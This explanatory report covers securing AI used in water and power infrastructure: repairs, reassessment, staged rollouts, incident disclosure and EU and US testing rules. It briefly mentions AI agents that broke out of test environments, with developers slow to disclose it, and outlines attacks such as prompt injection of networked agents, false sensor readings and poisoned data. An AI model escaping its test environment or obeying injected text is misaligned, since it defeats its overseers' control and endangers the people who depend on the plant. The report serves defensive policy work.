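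Operators may have to run without the AI for more than a few days. CI Fortify, a CISA initiative, advises them to plan for weeks or months of operating in isolation, possibly without help from vendors, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It also advises them to practise replacing systems or switching to manual processes. The advice is not binding, as Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) points out, but it is particularly relevant to AI that runs in a vendor's data centre, because a plant that disconnects from the internet loses that AI immediately.

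### Why repairs are harder than in ordinary software

Retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, whereas a programmer can often fix conventional software by correcting a few lines and leaving the rest alone. Suppose the old version of a model fails 40 of 1,000 test cases and the retrained one fails 25. The new version looks better, but it may have fixed 30 failures and introduced 15 others. If all 15 involve heavy rain, the plant has a new, unfamiliar weakness that will appear in the next storm. Engineers should therefore compare the versions case by case.

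It can also be hard to tell what needs repair. CISA lists longer recovery times as an effect of AI whose decisions people cannot explain. If the dosing model had been wrong even with correct readings, the engineer might have found which conditions led to low doses, but not why.

Even a finished repair may have to wait until the plant can stop the process for maintenance. If that happens only every six months and the repair could be ready at any time, the average wait is three months. If the repaired system then fails its final test at the plant, the next opportunity is six months away, and the plant depends on its fallback in the meantime.

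These problems are worse when many operators share a model. If 40 water companies use the same dosing model and it has a flaw, they may all need to switch it off in the same week and ask the same vendor for help. Removing it everywhere might do more harm than the flaw if some of the companies no longer have staff who can manage without it. Those companies could keep the model but narrow the range of doses it may set.

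### When to assess the system again

The assessment made at commissioning applies to a particular model, plant and staff, so the operator has to revisit it when any of these changes. A full assessment after every change would be too expensive, so the next table gives suggestions for what to repeat.

| Change | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates or retrains the model | A fixed set of test cases, including every attack that succeeded before |
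| The plant gets new equipment or a new water source | The model's accuracy and the alarm limits |
| The AI gets access to new data, tools or controls | The threat model, and the worst commands the AI could now give |
| The operator cuts staff or changes procedures | Whether people still check the AI's advice and can run the fallback |
| An incident or new research contradicts an assumption | Every test that relied on the assumption |

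Operators can easily overlook changes in staffing because the AI itself hasn't changed. If a plant reduces its night shift from three people to one, the model is as accurate as before, but the remaining employee may have no time to question its output.

Vendors may release too many updates for an operator to examine. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to adapt to rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. An operator can ask for the right to postpone updates, or for fewer and larger ones. Small changes also add up, so it makes sense to compare each new version with the last one that passed a full assessment, as well as the previous version.

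### Updating a few sites first

In a staged rollout, a vendor installs an update at a few sites and waits before extending it to the rest. In November 2026, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of company executives, said careful testing and staged rollouts were especially important because companies are upgrading so many systems at once (Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*). Its statement was about technology upgrades in general, but the reasoning also applies to AI models.

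Suppose an update contains a fault that has a 10% chance of appearing at each site in any week. If the vendor updates all 40 sites at once, the fault will appear at about four of them in the first week. The table shows how likely a smaller first stage is to reveal it.

| First stage | Chance that the fault appears before the wider rollout |
|---|---|
| 2 sites for 4 weeks | 57% |
| 4 sites for 4 weeks | 81% |
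| 4 sites for 8 weeks | 97% |

During the first stage, the fault can harm at most two or four sites. The figures depend on staff noticing the fault and on the first sites resembling the others. A vendor that starts with its most modern customers may learn little about plants with 20-year-old controllers. A staged rollout also offers little protection against a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until every site has the update.

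Waiting is risky when the update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. Waiting eight weeks would leave 36 sites exposed. A reasonable compromise is to restrict the AI at those sites immediately and install the repair in stages, but this is possible only if the sites' fallback works.

### Who needs to know

The utility in the example has learned something that other users of the model need to know. It should tell the vendor of the dosing model, the maker of the device that the intruder misused, and other water companies. Vendors also have to share information with operators.

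Most software vendors have a process for announcing security flaws. CISA wants contracts to require vendors to also give notice when the AI gives improper advice or takes inappropriate action. This matters because a model can be dangerous without a security flaw. If a dosing model recommends too little chlorine in very cold water, for example, the vendor might see no reason to issue a security notice, since no intruder has broken in.

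A useful clause would set a deadline and require the vendor to name the affected versions, the conditions under which the problem occurs and a temporary precaution. Without such a clause, customers may get a notice like Salesloft's first one about Drift, which did not mention the stolen tokens. Several AI developers took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers found out (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

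The clause binds only the company that signs it. A vendor that built its product on another developer's model needs a similar promise from that developer. Even then, privacy commitments to business customers may prevent the two companies from sharing everything they know, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

The usual practice for security flaws is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the maker gets time to repair it before the details become public. If the flaw affects several makers, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together. The US government also has a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which coordinates the repair of software flaws that AI tools find. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as dealing with vulnerabilities in software, so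 a model's bad advice would probably not qualify.

Many people do not know where to send such advice. A participant in the NIST workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour rather than a traditional security vulnerability, and said the answer was still unclear. The water plant's case involves both, because the weak access controls are a security flaw and the model's tendency to act on implausible readings is a behavioural one. If the utility reported each to a different organisation, neither might understand how the attack worked.

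AI incident databases collect cases so that others can learn from them, but they fill only part of the gap. Rao and colleagues found that each database uses its own criteria and that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets might never report an attack that staff stopped before anyone drank unsafe water.

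Information-sharing centres can circulate such cases among companies in the same sector, as WaterISAC does for water. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre devoted to AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the centre was still under discussion and he did not know when it would be ready (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Searches up to early December found no report of a launch. Operators can already use a playbook from CISA (2025) that explains how to share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, and how the agency protects and uses it. In October 2026, US agencies also encouraged organisations that train or test AI agents to report incidents and near misses voluntarily, according to the National Law Review.

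### One report for several recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a single form whose reports could go to all of these organisations. (This is not FLARE, the test of agents that restore power.) They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE's). Most collected little about the model beyond its name, although developers also need to know its version and whether the person used it directly or through another company's product.

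The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then creates a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter can send it to several of them at once, or download it and share it privately.

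The water company would answer no, yes and no. Its report could then reach the vendor, CERT and an incident database at the same time, with the account of the attack intact. But the software selects recipients partly by the name of the affected model, and a utility may not know which developer's model is inside the product it bought. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through the supply chain. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also does not replace legally required reports.

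A better form also does little to get reports from companies that would rather stay silent. Workshop participants told NIST that companies have few incentives to report incidents. One US law gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The House has passed an extension to 2035. A new council for government and industry lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

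The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would create a national board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. That could encourage people to speak openly after a disaster. But a near miss at one water plant would probably be too small for the board to investigate, even if 39 other plants had the same weakness.

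### How much to disclose

Every report of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of such reports would be an attractive target, so their software does not store them, but the recipients still do. If a reporter sends full details to ten organisations and each has a 1% chance of leaking them before the repair, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%.

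Secrecy also has dangers, because other operators cannot look for an attack they have never heard of, and a vendor under no public pressure may delay the repair. Cline removed its vulnerable agent only after Adnan Khan published the flaw, but publication also drew attention to it before the company had cancelled every exposed token.

Infrastructure operators often need a precaution more urgently than an explanation of the attack. The water company's vendor could tell all 40 customers to limit the model's doses and compare its log with the sensor's display. Attackers would learn something from this warning, but much less than from a description of how to alter the readings unnoticed. The vendor and the device's maker would receive the full details, and researchers could see them once most sites had installed the fix. A fixed publication date would keep the vendor from delaying the fix indefinitely,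 though it should allow for plants that can install updates only twice a year.

How long to withhold the details also depends on who already knows them. If only a researcher has found the flaw, keeping it secret for a few months may protect many plants. In the example, an attacker is already exploiting the flaw, so the other companies should receive the signs of the attack within hours, even at the risk of a leak.

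## What do governments require before and after release?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union (EU) nor the US federal government has an AI law in force that requires a water or electricity company's AI to pass a security test before it goes into service. The EU has passed such a law, but its rules for infrastructure start in December 2027. The US government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, most of which concern general-purpose models rather than the systems that utilities install.

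### Reviewing a model and reviewing a system

A model review assesses the harm a user could do with a model, such as finding flaws in software or getting help with a biological weapon. A system review covers attacks on an AI system in use in a particular place, such as changing its inputs or poisoning its data.

The results of a model review can be unrelated to whether the model is safe in a particular use. A small model that sets a water plant's chlorine dose cannot write code, so a model review would find nothing dangerous in it, but a false sensor reading could make it add too little chlorine. A language model that is highly skilled at hacking might be safe enough to summarise old maintenance records on a computer with no connection to the plant.

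Model reviews still help operators because they give early warning of what attackers will be able to do. The two kinds of review overlap when a language-model agent has access to a plant's network, since the agent could then use its hacking skills there after a prompt injection or its own mistake.

### Which infrastructure systems the EU law covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure (point 2 of the Act's Annex III). The lawmakers explain in *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) that a safety component directly protects the infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without it.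 One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It moved the start of the high-risk rules for infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even if a vendor describes the chlorine model as a way to save chemicals, it could still count, because a malfunction could make the water unsafe to drink.

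In spring and summer 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, consulted the public on draft guidelines that interpret the rule narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk under the draft only if its operator is a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a large water company with that status but not at a small one without it. Operators do not have to tell vendors whether they have the status, but they can demand a compliant product when they buy.

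The table pairs some of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its online guide to the Act.

| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | AI that predicts the load on a network |
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing |
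| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | AI that forecasts demand |

The draft leaves out demand forecasting because separate systems handle the core safety functions. It also leaves out AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect the grid's stability and lead to supply problems, but it considers the link to the harm too indirect.

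In a simulation by Chao and colleagues, a forecast error of 0.8% made part of a blackout recovery fail, which suggests that an indirect link can still be strong. The narrow reading does have a practical justification, because almost any AI at a utility affects the service somehow, and a broader rule would impose the same paperwork on many harmless tools.

The guidelines are not law, but national authorities will use them as a starting point. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It will have to reflect the new definition, which became law after the Commission wrote the draft.

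### A grid-control model and an intrusion detector

Suppose a vendor sells a model that monitors a transmission grid and disconnects some customers when it predicts a cascading failure. The buyer is a critical entity. The model is meant to prevent damage and acts without waiting for staff, so it is almost certainly high-risk.

If the model only displayed warnings, it would be less clear whether it is high-risk. The Commission uses anomaly detection for electricity grids as an example of both high-risk and exempt systems. It is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if staff check the anomalies and the output merely "enriches" their decisions. In a control room, the same warning may fit both descriptions. Vendors have an incentive to describe their products in the terms of the exempt example, though the new definition should make that harder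 if a missed warning would endanger people.

A vendor that lawfully sells one unit before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A grid-control model first sold in November 2027 could still be going into new control rooms in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. The design condition gives vendors a reason to avoid major improvements. A small security patch would probably not count as a significant change, but the term is open to interpretation.

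A utility might buy an AI intrusion detector that reads network traffic and alerts the security team. Under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, and the Commission's draft lists almost exactly this product as exempt. The water-plant detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested are harder to classify because they read physical measurements. An operator could use one to find intruders, failing pumps or both, and the exemption covers only finding intruders. If the detector could also close a valve, a false alarm might endanger people, and the vendor could hardly claim that the product was solely for cybersecurity.

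A detector that fails does no physical harm by itself, which may help explain the exemption, but an attacker who makes it fail can do everything else more easily. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements. Vendors and their customers will still mostly decide whether anyone tests an exempt detector with poisoned training data.

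### Who checks a high-risk system

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", usually the vendor. A utility that uses the product is a "deployer", but a utility that develops a system for its own use is also its provider, under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into service, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, which cover weaknesses such as poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of infrastructure systems carry out this assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. The Commission can later require outside assessment if self-assessment proves ineffective and enough qualified assessors are available.

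The provider must also keep technical documentation that lets the authorities check its work. But a provider that tests its product only against weak attacks can accurately document a good result, and an official who reads the file may not notice the problem unless they know which attacks are missing.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that retrains its model every month can therefore describe the retraining once and avoid 12 assessments a year. But if someone poisoned one month's data, the planned retraining would produce a model that nobody had assessed, and the provider would see no reason to assess it.

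Before release, the Act applies to tests in real-world conditions but not to laboratory research and testing. A vendor that wanted to try a high-risk model at a working pumping station before selling it would need a testing plan describing the trial's aims, methods, duration and monitoring.

The July amendments also address the lack of information about a model's history. CISA can only advise US operators to ask for such information in their contracts. In the EU, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help the supplier will give. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. Free open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

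A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Developers of general-purpose assistants have good reason to include this prohibition in their terms. A utility that connected such an assistant to its pumps despite the prohibition would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the developer's help.

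### What the EU requires after release

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems as long as they are in use. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, which may come from deployers, so waiting for complaints would not be enough (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*). The original Act called for a binding template for the monitoring plan. The amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by September 2, 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start.

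Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

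The provider can submit an incomplete first report. The two-day limit applies to a disruption only if it is both serious and irreversible. A blackout that ends after six hours is arguably reversible. If it seriously injured someone, the provider would have 15 days to report it, and if it caused no serious harm of any kind, the provider might not have to report it under this article.

After an incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. At a water plant, staff could switch to a conventional controller immediately, because that doesn't change the model. The provider would have to inform the authorities before retraining the model.

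Most infrastructure incidents may never be reported to the authorities under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission's draft guidance gives critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, as an example of this overlap. NIS2 has a shorter deadline, requiring a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

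A utility that built its own model would therefore report a blackout under NIS2. A small software vendor not covered by NIS2 would presumably still have to report under the AI Act. If the utility had bought the model from that vendor, both companies could report the same blackout to different authorities. Neither authority would have all the information unless they compared the reports.

Two other parts of the AI Act already apply. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Act does not require any particular level of knowledge. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, under rules that began to apply in August 2025. These evaluations are mostly model review, and the developer does not need to know which utilities will use the model.

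### Voluntary testing in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that it gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for contact with AI developers before they release their most advanced models. The order has three main steps, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes:

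1. The government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model meets that definition and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The government and the developer together choose the partners that receive early access.

If the partners include companies that defend power grids or write control software, they could matter more to infrastructure than the test, because they would have time to find and repair flaws before attackers could use the same model.

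The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of models. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for government access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it could make US companies less competitive (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

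The government was already testing models by agreement. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reached agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test the companies' models before and after release. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

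Developers often supply these models with some or all of their safeguards removed. This makes sense in a model review, because a determined user may get around the safeguards and testers want to know the worst that could happen. But the results are less useful to a utility that wants to know how well the finished product, with its safeguards on, would resist a false maintenance manual.

NIST's planned infrastructure profile is closer to system review. In NIST's *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley list features that could make infrastructure AI more trustworthy. A plant monitoring system, for example, should withstand hostile inputs, and someone should check whether it is still operating in the range of conditions in which testers verified it. An optimisation system should lose performance gradually under stress and alert its supervisors. The note also emphasises robustness against attackers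 at every stage of a system's life, and invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. The profile will add detail to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, so vendors will be free to ignore it unless a customer or a law requires it.

### Where US rules are binding

Some binding US rules affect AI in infrastructure even though they weren't written for it. For example, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid apply to the computers that AI runs on. CISA's new directives on fixing software flaws, which MeriTalk reported the day after the executive order, bind federal agencies but not private utilities.

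The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law, calls for many operators to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and then postponed the final version to 2026. Because the law concerns cyber incidents, it could apply to a blackout caused by a poisoned forecasting model, but it would not apply to one caused by an ordinary model error.

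States have gone further in some respects. New York's new reporting duty for utilities gives the regulator an inventory of their AI but does not require any tests. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires those who deploy AI that controls critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy that considers recognised standards, including NIST's framework. This could give NIST's voluntary advice some legal weight. New York and California have also passed laws on the most advanced models, while a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

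The American AI Security Act, a bill now before two House committees, would make model review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first releasing them and again before releasing substantially modified versions. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

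The review would take up to 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The table compares the main measures. It leaves out rules that require only reports or policies.

| Measure | What it reviews | Who does the review | Is it binding? |
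|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules for infrastructure | The system | The provider | From December 2027 |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The model | The developer | Yes |
| US executive order | The model | The government | No |
| US testing agreements | The model | The government | No |
| American AI Security Act | The model | The government | Only if it becomes law |
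| NIST infrastructure profile (planned) | The system | Operators and suppliers | No |

The EU requires companies to review their own products, while US government experts run tests that companies can decline. None of these measures requires an independent test of an AI system before a plant puts it into service.

### Should review be mandatory?

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace government oversight, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job. Another reason to make testing mandatory is that developers that expect a bad result, or are racing a competitor, have the most reason to opt out of a voluntary scheme. Attackers need only one capable model, so a scheme that covers nine out of ten developers may give infrastructure much less than 90% of the protection that full coverage would.

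Supporters of voluntary review worry that mandatory review would delay releases and hurt competitiveness. They can also point to the more than 40 evaluations that developers allowed without a legal requirement, often with the models' safeguards turned off. If the law required developers to submit their models, they might provide only what it demanded. But the number of evaluations is weak evidence that voluntary review works, because it does not show whether any developer fixed a flaw or delayed a release as a result.

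The EU's experience gives a different reason for caution. Its binding rules depended on technical standards that were late, so lawmakers postponed the rules by 16 months. Companies that had prepared for the original 2026 deadline had done so earlier than they needed to. A voluntary scheme can start before the standards are ready and help develop them.

The word "voluntary" may also overstate how free developers are. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order voluntary in form but notes that it creates substantial institutions, including classified testing by the NSA. Later that month, the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to restrict two of Anthropic's models after their release. A developer that skips a voluntary review may therefore face the same concerns later, when customers already depend on its product.

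A compulsory review can also go unfinished if the agency responsible has too few staff. The American AI Security Act's default rule protects developers from endless delay, but it also lets models go on sale before the NSA has finished reviewing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA can review four models at a time and each takes 45 days. It can then complete about 32 reviews a year. If developers submit 50 new or substantially modified models, 18 can go on sale without a finished review. Doubling the staff would solve this, whereas removing the default rule would leave those 18 models waiting for review.

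Neither approach to model review can stop attackers from downloading a capable model from a developer abroad. Operators therefore need systems that can withstand attackers who use one, whatever the government decides about domestic releases.

Mandatory review is easier to justify for installed systems than for general-purpose models. Delaying an installation mainly affects one plant, which can usually keep running as before, whereas a delay to a leading model affects everyone who might have used it for defence. A bad installed system can also cause irreversible harm.

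The main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand both AI and industrial equipment. If 2,000 infrastructure systems each needed 30 working days from an outside expert, that would be 60,000 days, or a year's full-time work for about 270 experts. A government could begin with systems that act without human approval. If those made up a tenth of the total, about 27 experts would be enough, and advisory systems could continue with self-assessment.
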